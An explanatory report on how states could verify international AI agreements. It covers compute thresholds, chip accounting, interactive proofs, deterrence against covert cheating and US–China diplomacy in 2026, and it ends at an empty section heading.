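# Verifying International AI Agreements: What a Verifier Must Establish and How

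## Background: AI agreements and why computing power can be checked

To verify an international AI agreement, one party, the Verifier, uses evidence about another, the Prover, to judge whether it is keeping the agreed rules. When two states agree to the same rules, each is usually both Verifier and Prover. The rules might limit the size of the AI systems a state may build, set the tests a system must pass before anyone uses it, or reserve certain military decisions for people. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have discussed such rules since at least 2024, but neither has published a way to check compliance.

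Verification differs from monitoring, enforcement and confidence-building. Monitoring means collecting information, such as a satellite photograph of a building or a reading from an electricity meter. It becomes verification when somebody judges that information against a particular rule. Enforcement is what a state does after a finding of breach, such as imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement. Confidence-building lowers the chance that rivals misread each other, without requiring anyone to prove anything. In November 2026, for example, American and Chinese defence officials met for two days in Washington to discuss crisis communications, and a maritime working group spent three days in Shanghai on the risk of unsafe encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Talks like these may make a later agreement easier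 to reach, but they give neither navy any evidence that the other has changed its conduct.

### Why a rule that suits both sides can fail

Suppose States A and B fear that a race to build ever larger AI systems will end in an accident that harms them both, so they promise restraint. Each then decides in private whether to keep the promise. The numbers below are invented values for the four possible outcomes, with A's value first.

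| | B keeps the rule | B secretly breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A secretly breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint, worth 3 to each, to an open race, worth 1 to each. But if B complies, A gets 4 by cheating and 3 by complying, and if B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both cheat and get 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

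Evidence of cheating can make compliance the better choice for A. Let p be the probability that B catches a breach early, and assume that B then drops its own restraint, so that both get 1. Cheating on a compliant B now brings A an expected 4(1 − p) + 1p, or 4 − 3p, against 3 for compliance, so A does better by complying once p exceeds one third. That threshold depends on the invented numbers. A state that expected a decisive military lead from winning the race might value successful cheating at 10 instead of 4, and p would then have to exceed seven ninths, about 78 per cent.

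The problem remains even if neither state is tempted to exploit the other. Suppose the 4 in the table were a 2, so that each state would rather comply with a compliant partner than cheat on it. Each would still fear being the only one to comply. A would then do better by complying only if it thought B was more likely than not to comply, and without evidence it may well doubt that. Two honest governments can end up in a race this way, and either would gain from being able to prove its own compliance.

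### What there is to count

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. A program combines the weights with an input to produce an output. In training, the developer passes enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce its errors. Inference is running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to operate other software.

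Both jobs consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, and engineers measure them in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for every token (a word or a piece of one), and inference takes about two. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 10^26 FLOP.

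Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers use AI chips, which perform many thousands of such operations at once. They connect thousands of these chips in data centres, which are buildings with the electricity and cooling the chips need. The word "compute" covers both the chips and the amount of calculation they do.

A developer also needs data and algorithms (the methods by which a model learns), but these are hard for a Verifier to track because they are so easy to copy. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fit on a two-terabyte drive the size of a phone, and a person can memorize an algorithmic idea and carry it across a border. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects. Each does a limited amount of work per second, draws power while doing it, and comes from one of a small number of advanced factories. If a Verifier knows how many chips a state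 has and how fast they run, it can multiply to find the most training the state could have done in a given time.

Governments already treat chips as something they can control. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains that the rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries. Counting the chips in each country therefore doesn't show who is using them, since a chip in Malaysia can work for a customer in China. Sales records have gaps too, and CNA mentions a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. A register of American exports would also miss the chips that China makes itself. Trump told reporters on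 20 November that "China makes chips too", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better algorithms produce the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and give it some of the large model's ability. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. A state that used such methods might never start a training run large enough to exceed a compute limit. The case for limiting compute is that chips can be counted, but the parties to an agreement have to decide whether such a limit still tracks the danger that worries them.

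### The example agreement

This report tests the methods against one hypothetical agreement throughout. States A and B promise that neither will carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP unless it declares the run in advance and tests the resulting model before deploying it. The agreement bans nothing outright, and it does not restrict smaller training runs or inference. California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model.

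How much equipment would a state need to break the rule? The number of chips equals the total FLOP divided by the useful work of one chip over the whole run:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × seconds)

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, rates its H100, a chip from 2022, at just under 10^15 FLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. No real run reaches this peak, because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory and from other chips. Meta reported reaching 38 to 43 per cent of peak when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40 per cent, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, is a fair assumption. At that rate, one chip performs about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP in 180 days (about 15.6 million seconds), so performing 10^26 FLOP in that time takes about 16,000 chips.

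The same computation takes fewer chips if they are newer or run for longer. Nvidia rates the B200, from its later Blackwell generation, at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for the same numerical precision.

| Chip, at 40% of peak | Run of 180 days | Run of one year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 16,000 chips | about 7,900 chips |
| B200 | about 7,100 chips | about 3,500 chips |

Sixteen thousand H100s draw more than 11 megawatts before cooling, which makes them hard to hide. A violator with modern chips and a year to spare, the case in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, is harder for the Verifier to detect because it needs fewer than a quarter as many chips. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak rate again, could roughly halve that number. A fixed FLOP threshold therefore becomes harder to police as chips improve.

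### US–China diplomacy in 2026

Washington and Beijing have announced nothing much like the agreement between A and B. After a summit in Beijing in May, Chinese officials said that the two countries would pursue a dialogue on AI, but little came of it over the summer. At the next summit, in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel for messages about serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times'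 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

All of this is confidence-building. A can use an incident channel to tell B that one of A's models has attacked a foreign network, but the channel gives B no new way to check that report or to detect incidents that A doesn't report.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human taking part (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He considered this a major achievement of the trip. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement from the talks. According to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's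 account says Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention military limits. The report also raises the question of whether a person can approve an operation as a whole or a commander must confirm each strike. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted at the end of the month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower statement in November 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

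Even a precise text would give a Verifier very little to check here. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An outside observer would struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a strike carefully or simply approved it on a computer's advice. Counting chips does not help, because the same chips are used in both cases.

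Trump went further on 20 November and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ could report no details of their content or timing. The day before, Trump had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the Nvidia scandal had probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety, because Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and does not know whom to talk to. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' approval yields "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies exist that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-through. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December. As of the start of December, neither government had published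 any procedure for checking what the other does with AI.

### The dispute over whether verification is possible

Some in Washington think that no such procedure could work. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, argued on Fox News in September that the comparison with Cold War arms control fails because nobody could verify whether China was honouring a commitment on AI. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press. In terms of the payoff table, Sacks sets p, the chance of catching a breach, close to zero. If he is right, the table supports his conclusion that the United States should not bind itself. The distrust is mutual. The same report quotes a social media account with links to Chinese state media, which also demanded evidence, insisting that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had demonstrated that safety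 rules work on its own companies.

Ben Harack, a researcher affiliated with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes the opposing case. He was first author of the 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, and in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) he builds on it to argue that checking AI behaviour "is possible, but it is not trivial". He relies mainly on computing techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its secret data and show the other party only the result, in a form the other can trust. OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, has already demonstrated a version of this with the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

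Harack thinks the security features of present chips are probably good enough for commercial models, but concedes that he would not rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them. He expects a robust system to take a few more years of research, engineering and policymaking. The demonstration weakens the objection that states could never allow checks without revealing their secrets. But because the organisations in it all took part willingly, it is no evidence that a Verifier would catch a state that cheated in a hidden data centre.

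Sacks offered no technical argument in the remarks the Associated Press reports, and he spoke of AI commitments as if they were all alike. A promise to keep humans in charge of military operations may be nearly impossible to check, while a limit on very large training runs is not. For the agreement between A and B, the dispute is over whether B could find several thousand chips that A wanted to hide, and whether B could determine what A's declared chips had computed without A handing over its models.

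## Who proves what to whom

Verification needs a Prover, a Verifier, a claim, evidence for the claim, a channel that carries the evidence to the Verifier, and people who rely on the verdict. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines the Prover only as a state that claims to be trying to demonstrate its compliance, so the Prover may be lying.

Suppose A claims that 20,000 of its H100s ran only inference during March. Its evidence is a month of electricity readings from the building that houses them. The channel consists of the meter, the people who installed it and the data line that carries the readings to B. B's analysts, acting as the Verifier, conclude that the readings fit the claim. B's president relies on that conclusion when deciding whether to continue B's own restraint. B's allies also rely on it, although they have seen none of the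 readings.

Things can go wrong at any of these points. The claim may be so vague that no meter reading could contradict it. A may have designed a training job to draw power in the same pattern as inference, or somebody may have altered the meter. B's analysts may make a mistake, or their superiors may want a particular answer. The channel matters more for AI than it did for missiles, because nobody can see a computation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about what it is computing. Most of B's evidence about A's chips therefore has to come through devices, many of them inside A's buildings.

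### Where the terms come from

The words Prover and Verifier come from theoretical computer science. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff described a proof as a conversation between the two. The Prover has unlimited computing power and may lie. The Verifier has limited power but can toss coins in secret and ask questions that the Prover cannot predict.

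A standard teaching example uses two balls, one red and one green, that are otherwise identical. The Verifier is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The Prover then has to say whether he swapped them. She is right every time if the colours differ, but if they are the same, she can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, about one in a million.

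Two properties make this a proof system:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest Prover convinces the Verifier with high probability (here, with certainty).
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no Prover, however clever, convinces the Verifier except with low probability (here, 1 in 2^k after k rounds).

Textbooks usually set the two probabilities at two thirds and one third, because repetition can then make both errors arbitrarily small. The 1985 paper also introduced zero-knowledge proofs, from which the Verifier learns only that the statement is true. The colour-blind man becomes convinced that the balls differ without learning which one is red. Such proofs appeal to rival states because each would like to prove that a model obeys a rule without handing over the model.

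Completeness in this sense is a property of the checking procedure, whereas a complete declaration is one that leaves out nothing it should contain. Suppose A has 41 data centres and declares 40. The declaration is incomplete, and if B's procedure accepts it, the procedure has failed on soundness. If A instead has 40 and declares them all, but B rejects the declaration because a faulty meter gave an odd reading, the declaration is complete and B's procedure has failed on completeness.

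### What is lost when the claim concerns chips

In the ball game, both people look at the same two balls, but B has only A's description of what A's chips did. A proof about that description is of little use if the description is false. For example, A could publish a cryptographic commitment to its job records, which is a short string that fixes the records without revealing them, and then prove mathematically that no job in them exceeds 10^26 FLOP. B would still not know whether the records list every job or whether the chips ran the jobs listed. A device or a person has to connect the records to the chips, and the mathematics doesn't guarantee that either can be trusted.

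Repetition is also much less useful for physical checks. Each coin toss is independent of the last, so a bluff that survives one round will probably fail within a few more. But every visit to A's declared data centres misses an undeclared one for the same reason, so twenty visits are no more likely than one to reveal it. No theorem covers every possible way to cheat a physical check, either. A meter is accurate to one per cent only if nobody has interfered with it. Physical checks also go out of date, unlike mathematical proofs, because a cluster that was compliant on Monday can begin a forbidden run on Tuesday.

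The agreement between A and B is also difficult to verify because much of it is a negative claim, that no undeclared run above the threshold has taken place. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but needs a great deal of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. Verifiers usually ask for declarations, which give them definite statements to test, and then search separately for anything the declarations omit. B has to judge how good that search was, and cannot calculate its confidence in the result as exactly as the odds in the ball game.

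### Who could deceive whom

The table shows several ways the roles can fit together. Each arrow points from the party that offers evidence to the party that receives it.

| Structure | In the agreement between A and B | Who could deceive whom |
|---|---|---|
| One-way, direct | A → B | A could hide a run from B. B could use its access to spy, or accuse A falsely. |
| Reciprocal, direct | A → B and B → A | Each could do all of this to the other. Together they could mislead other states. |
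| Unilateral | B watches A from outside | A could hide or stage what B sees. B could misreport it to its allies. |
| Indirect | A → third party → B | A could deceive the third party, which could itself favour A or B. |
| Nested | A's company → A's government → B | The company could deceive its government, or the two could deceive B together. |

A one-way arrangement makes sense if only one state could break the rule. If B owned just 2,000 H100s, it would need about four years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so it would have little to prove beyond the number of its chips. With two large AI powers, the arrangement has to be reciprocal. Reciprocity discourages each side from demanding access mainly to spy, because the other can demand the same access in return. It may also tempt both to agree on weak checks if each wants some room to cheat, which would make the verdict less reliable for other states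 that depend on it.

All but one of these structures are cooperative, meaning that the Prover takes part. The exception, unilateral verification, works without the Prover's help if the forbidden activity is hard to hide. Harack and colleagues give the example of the naval treaties of the early twentieth century, which needed no inspections because the parties thought that nobody could build a fleet in secret. Satellites and spies can likewise help B find a large data centre that A has not declared. But they cannot give B reliable, continuing access to the details of what A's chips compute, so Harack and colleagues think unilateral methods are of limited use for rules about computation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that intelligence makes it difficult to convince third parties, who have trouble checking a finding that rests on secret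 sources.

Verification is direct if the Verifier examines the activity itself, and indirect if it relies on someone else's examination. In Harack and colleagues' scheme, an international inspectorate verifies directly if its inspectors enter A's data centres, and indirectly if it only assesses A's domestic regulator. Civil aviation, shipping and finance all have versions of the indirect model, in which an outside body judges whether a state has put international standards into its own law. Verifiers tend to prefer direct checks because the information is more reliable, while Provers tend to prefer indirect ones because an intermediary can keep their secrets from the other side. The choice of which institution should act as Verifier depends partly on how to settle that conflict.

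The nested structure is probably closest to how the United States and China would begin, since private companies train most of the largest models. It requires A's regulator both to detect breaches by A's companies and to report them to B. If the regulator discovered six in ten breaches and told B about half of those, B would hear of only three in ten, even if its own analysts never made a mistake.

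The link between company and government is currently weak in both the United States and China. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no US federal law or regulation obliges AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The White House accord on superintelligence commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems, but does not require them to tell a regulator. The Chinese government has much more power over its companies. But Delo reports that it divides supervision among several agencies, some without the technical capacity, and that many of the best experts work in private institutes with no authority to demand access to a company's most advanced models.

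Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But they have no rule that places an independent outsider inside a laboratory throughout development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed such an arrangement, which would give an evaluator the same access as an employee while a model is in training. Until something similar exists, a company could mislead either government into sincerely giving the other a false assurance.

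### A party that cheats only if it can get away with it

How thorough B's checks need to be depends on the kind of opponent B expects. Cryptographers long worked mainly with two kinds. A semi-honest party follows the rules of a protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious party may do anything. Protocols that withstand malicious parties tend to be much slower, and assuming malice can seem too pessimistic for companies or governments with a reputation to protect. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell proposed an intermediate kind, the covert party, which will break any rule if it expects to escape detection but does not want to be caught.

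A protocol against a party that can be deterred by the risk of being caught has to catch cheating with at least some fixed probability ε, the deterrence factor. In one construction, the first party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the second opens all but one, chosen at random, then uses the remaining one. With ten copies, a party that corrupts one escapes only if the second party leaves that copy unopened, so ε is nine tenths. Reducing the chance of escape to one in a million would take far more work, which is unnecessary if a nine-tenths chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating.

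Harack and colleagues adopt this picture for states, which they imagine demonstrating their compliance while looking for ways around the checks. If G is what A gains from cheating undetected and L is what A loses if B catches it, A does better to comply when

ε > G ÷ (G + L)

Here ε is the same quantity as p in the background section, and the payoffs there (G = 1, L = 2) again give a threshold of one third.

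B can reach a useful value of ε without examining every job. Suppose A splits a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 pieces of 10^23 FLOP each and hides them among 100,000 small jobs that it declares as unrelated, so that one job in a hundred is part of the run. If B examines 300 jobs at random and recognises every piece it examines, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If B recognises a piece only half the time, the chance falls to 78 per cent. That is still ample for the original payoffs, but it would be right at the limit if A valued successful cheating at 10, where the required probability was seven ninths. These figures assume that A can't predict which jobs B will pick, and that the forbidden run is somewhere among the declared jobs.

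Carelessness doesn't fit the model well. Suppose A is honest, but one in a hundred of its job records contains a clerical error. B's sample of 300 would then contain about three faulty records on average, which matches the number of pieces of the hidden run it would contain in the previous example. B can't distinguish the two cases by counting discrepancies. It has to examine what is wrong with each record and let A explain, and A needs to have kept enough evidence to do so. If B assumes that every discrepancy comes from deliberate cheating, it will eventually accuse an honest partner. The threat of punishment is also less effective against accidental errors, although it gives A a reason to keep better records.

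A party that is willing to be caught presents the opposite problem. An article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and strategy, discusses a US–China agreement very close to the one between A and B, in which both sides declare large training runs in advance. The article assumes that the two states want to avoid surprising each other. That is plausible if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, but the article concedes that a large enough lead might give the leading state a durable and decisive advantage. A's payoff might then be 4 whether or not B catches it, in which case L is negative and even certain detection would not deter A.

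Verification could still give B a warning. If a run takes 180 days, detecting it after two months leaves B about four months to react, while detecting it after the last day may leave B no time. The parties could also increase the penalty for being caught. Harack and colleagues suggest that each might keep some of its chips on neutral territory, where a state that left the agreement would lose them.

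A government that doesn't mind being caught might also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach, or could presume that it conceals a more serious one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Without such a presumption, any violator could escape a finding by refusing inspection. But states sometimes refuse for other reasons. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him. After the 2003 invasion, American-led teams found none of the weapons stockpiles that Washington had alleged. A military that refuses to open a data centre to inspectors may be hiding a forbidden training run, or it may be protecting operations unrelated to the agreement.

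### Three approaches, and what each asks the Verifier to trust

Every arrangement requires some trust, but A and B can choose where to place it. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) distinguish oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Chinese and Western researchers wrote the paper together, and the Safe AI Forum, which arranges dialogues between scientists from both sides, published it in late November. The researchers treat the three approaches as complementary and say the methods vary in maturity. The approaches differ most in whom or what B would have to trust.

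Ordinary oversight relies on people with access to a laboratory, such as inspectors, auditors, regulators or evaluators. B has to trust that they are honest and competent, and that A has not staged a harmless scene for them. If they work for A's government, B has to trust that government as well. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that recent rules in the EU, the United States and China rely on this institutional side of verification and require developers to report on their own systems, but warns that such reports do not replace external oversight. If B sent its own inspector, it would not have to depend on A's regulator, but A would have to trust that the inspector was not a spy.

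With a proof, B has to trust far fewer people. It needs to believe the mathematics, which independent experts can examine, and to know that the proof-checking software works correctly. Dong argues for such methods in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University in August 2026. He says cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. He adds that mathematical proof can sometimes establish how code written by a model will behave.

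These two uses of proof need different amounts of trust. If B has the code, it is in the same position as the man with the two balls, and soundness has nearly its original meaning. To learn which model A ran last night, B also needs a record that came from A's chips. B can use cryptography to check that nobody has changed the record since it was made, but must trust a piece of hardware to have made it correctly.

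Infrastructure-based verification, in its simplest form, relies on hardware such as security features in the chips or monitoring devices attached to them. B then has to trust whoever designed, manufactured, installed and guarded the equipment. If A makes the chips, B has good reason to worry that they contain a hidden feature that reports whatever A wants. Baker and colleagues regard untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for methods built into chips, and prefer that both sides vet any separate monitoring devices. Such equipment reduces B's dependence on A's word only if experts whom B trusts have been able to examine it.

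In practice the approaches overlap. In one design from Harack and colleagues, hardware in A's data centres produces cryptographic commitments to the data that A's chips process. A later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both states build and guard together. Computers there check that the data matches the commitments and run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building. Inspectors from both states check the hardware at both locations and then keep monitoring it. B relies on mathematics to link the data to the commitments, on equipment to record the right data, and on people to notice any tampering with the equipment.

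Combining methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. Two methods that each miss a fifth of violations will together miss only one in 25 if their failures are independent. But if both depend on the same secret key inside the same chip, stealing that key defeats both. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest running two systems side by side that share no trusted components.

Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably circumvent the chip-based and device-based methods until research and infrastructure advance substantially, but that methods relying on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. If A and B signed their agreement tomorrow, B would therefore have to start by trusting mostly people, including some who work for A.

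## Turning a commitment into claims that evidence can settle

B needs a claim that the evidence could prove wrong, whether it relies on inspectors, mathematics or meters. Political commitments are seldom stated that way. Leaders promise to develop AI responsibly or to keep it under human control, and officials then have to decide what an inspector should look for. Before comparing verification methods, Shih and colleagues address how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims".

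### Would a breach leave evidence?

One way to test a draft commitment is to ask what would be different in the world if A broke it, and whether B could find out. Harack and colleagues call a commitment verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it would produce evidence that could reach the Verifier. This standard is generous because it assumes a perfect instrument, one that would reveal a breach and nothing else about A. A commitment is verifiable in practice only if the parties can build a real instrument that works well enough, with a financial cost and a loss of secrecy that both accept.

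| A's promise | What a breach would leave behind |
|---|---|
| A has no intention of using AI for aggression | Nothing, until A acts |
| A will publish its largest model by 1 June | No model to download, as anyone can see |
| A will not build cyberweapons | Files on ordinary computers, which A can hide |
| A will carry out no undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP | Thousands of chips at work for months, with the electricity, buildings and staff they need |

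Harack and colleagues exclude agreements that are only about intentions from their study because B can't check a declaration of intent, though it may help to establish a norm. They also exclude promises that anyone can easily check, such as the one to publish a model. Some visible acts still need closer inspection, because a state that delivers 10,000 chips on time may have tampered with them first.

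The promise about cyberweapons passes the test only in theory. Harack and colleagues estimate that a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware is enough to create such a weapon, so there may be no evidence outside the room where someone builds it. By contrast, they put the cost of training even a middling AI system in 2025 at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars.

The drafters can turn an intention into something B can check only if they find an act that a state with the bad intention would need to perform and a state with a good one would not. Sometimes no such act exists. Laboratories developing vaccines and laboratories developing biological weapons may do much of the same work, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol. The same difficulty arises when AI is used for computer security. Someone who wants to repair a flaw in a program and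 someone who wants to exploit it may send a model identical requests, and the model has no information that would distinguish the two people.

Drafters can sometimes avoid this problem by regulating an earlier stage. B can't see what A plans to do with a model, but it may be able to tell whether A trained one. Harack and colleagues prefer rules of this kind and compare them with agreements that cover coal and steel instead of tanks. They concede that such rules are blunt. A limit on training applies equally to models for repairing software and models for breaking into it.

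### Positive and negative claims

Suppose A claims that it trained a particular model on particular data, using particular code. This is a positive claim, so A can produce the records, and B can have part of the training repeated to see whether it gives the same result. A's claim that it carried out no other large training run is a negative one, and A has no record of something that didn't happen.

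B can establish a negative claim only by accounting for everything that might make it false, just as a mathematician doing a proof by exhaustion lists every possibility and rules out each one. This works only if the list is finite. Nobody could list every algorithm that A's researchers have thought of, but A has a finite number of chips, and each performs a finite number of operations in a day. The more of that total B can attribute to permitted work, the less A could have used for forbidden work.

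Suppose A owns 40,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak, they can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 180 days. If B can explain three quarters of this, the remaining quarter is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, too little for a run above 10^26. But A could save a half-trained model and resume training later. Over a year, the unexplained quarter comes to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is enough. To rule out a forbidden run, B would have to explain just over 80 per cent of the chips' capacity over one year, and about 90 per cent over two.

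The total number of chips must also be right, because an account of the known ones will mislead B if A makes others in secret. Harack and colleagues are somewhat reassured that any money and engineers A puts into its known chip factories are unavailable for secret ones, which gives B a rough idea of how many chips the account could be missing.

Baker and colleagues considered accounting for other resources, such as electricity, instead of the work of chips. But electricity has so many other uses that B would have to look into much more of A's economy. Even an account of chips is intrusive, because it has to include work that no rule restricts, such as a weather simulation run on AI chips. Otherwise A could hide a training run by calling it a weather simulation.

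### Two vague pledges, rewritten

Baker and colleagues show that many different policies lead to the same verification problem once drafters restate them as rules on models, data and code. For example, a promise to stop developing a dangerous model becomes a rule against producing a more capable model from it. The restated rule is never quite the same as the original pledge, but in each case B has to find out which models, data and code A used, and then test them.

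A pledge by two states not to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, is hard to verify because "race" describes a motive as much as an act, and there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. They turn part of that aim into limits on the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which the parties would check by tracking chips.

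B can check a limit in FLOP, because it can calculate a training run's total from the size of the model and the amount of data, provided it has evidence that both figures are true. However, the new rule no longer covers a race by other means. A and B could each stop at 9 × 10^25 FLOP and compete to find better algorithms, and one might still reach superintelligence first. Scher and colleagues would restrict dangerous research too, which would partly address this problem, but a few researchers with a new idea leave much less evidence than a data centre does. The limit would also apply to large models that nobody considers dangerous.

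Baker and colleagues doubt that states could hold back a given capability indefinitely by limiting compute, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They suggest using verification to monitor the most advanced models, so that states can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

The second pledge is that neither state will release AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons. The states could rewrite this as a rule that neither may train a large model on any genetic sequence from a list of dangerous ones. B could search the training data for those sequences. But Harack and colleagues warn that a model might work out dangerous methods from widely known science, so A could obey the rule and still produce the model that both states wanted to prevent. B also could not be sure that all of the data was free of the listed sequences. Baker and colleagues'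 analysis suggests that B might be able to verify a rule about 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily one about 100 per cent, because A could train on the last small portion with too little computation for B to notice.

The drafters could instead require a model to score below an agreed level on a test of how much it helps with biological weapons before any large-scale release. This rule is closer to the danger, but it no longer singles out terrorists, so a vaccine researcher would lose the same help. The rule also depends on how well the agreed test predicts what people can do with the model, and it doesn't cover small-scale use, although a terrorist group may need only one copy. Baker and colleagues treat writing good rules as a separate, unsolved problem, and recommend cautious thresholds that the parties review as they learn more.

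### Which kinds of agreement could states verify?

Harack and colleagues sorted possible AI agreements into five families and judged whether states could verify an example of each in 2025, when they wrote, and after five years of serious effort. They rated two examples of regulation separately because the prospects for verifying them differ so much.

| Family | Example | In 2025 | After five years of effort |
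|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work jointly towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect dangerous computations and respond to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Set rules for computation in data centres | No | Yes |
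| Regulate | Set rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The limits are political because a state that gives away knowledge or chips must accept some risk that the recipient will misuse them. Even sharing knowledge can involve a negative claim, if the sender promises to hold nothing back. Pooling works best because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to see where their contributions go. The European Coal and Steel Community gave its members this information for industries central to their security and prosperity.

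An emergency system is harder to agree on because a device that lets other states shut down a runaway AI system might also let an enemy shut down one that is working properly during a war. If each state had a veto to prevent this, the emergency system might rarely operate.

Harack and colleagues made four assumptions that they regard as pessimistic. They assumed that developers can train one large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so B can't look only at large sites. They also assumed that algorithms will improve rapidly, which would let A do more with the same chips. Finally, they assumed that armies and intelligence services will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to regulate even that work in detail. If any of these assumptions is wrong, B's job should be easier than the ratings imply.

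The agreement between A and B belongs with the rules for data centres, for which the answer changes from "no" to "yes". That "yes" is a forecast by experts. Besides the four assumptions, it depends on governments spending several years building the necessary equipment. Several of the proposed methods also rely on a neutral data centre. Harack and colleagues say the security problems of such a facility have no publicly known robust solution, and they describe its feasibility as a major crux for the whole field.

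Commitments on AI-enabled weapons are hard to verify for both technical and political reasons. The parties can inspect a data centre's hardware and then keep watching it because it stays in one place, but a drone moves around, may carry only one chip, and could have its software changed by its owner after the inspectors leave. A permanent monitoring device might reveal the drone's location, and an inspector who learned enough to predict its behaviour might also learn how to defeat it. Limits on large-scale computing don't help much, since small AI systems are often good enough for narrow military tasks.

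### The four findings

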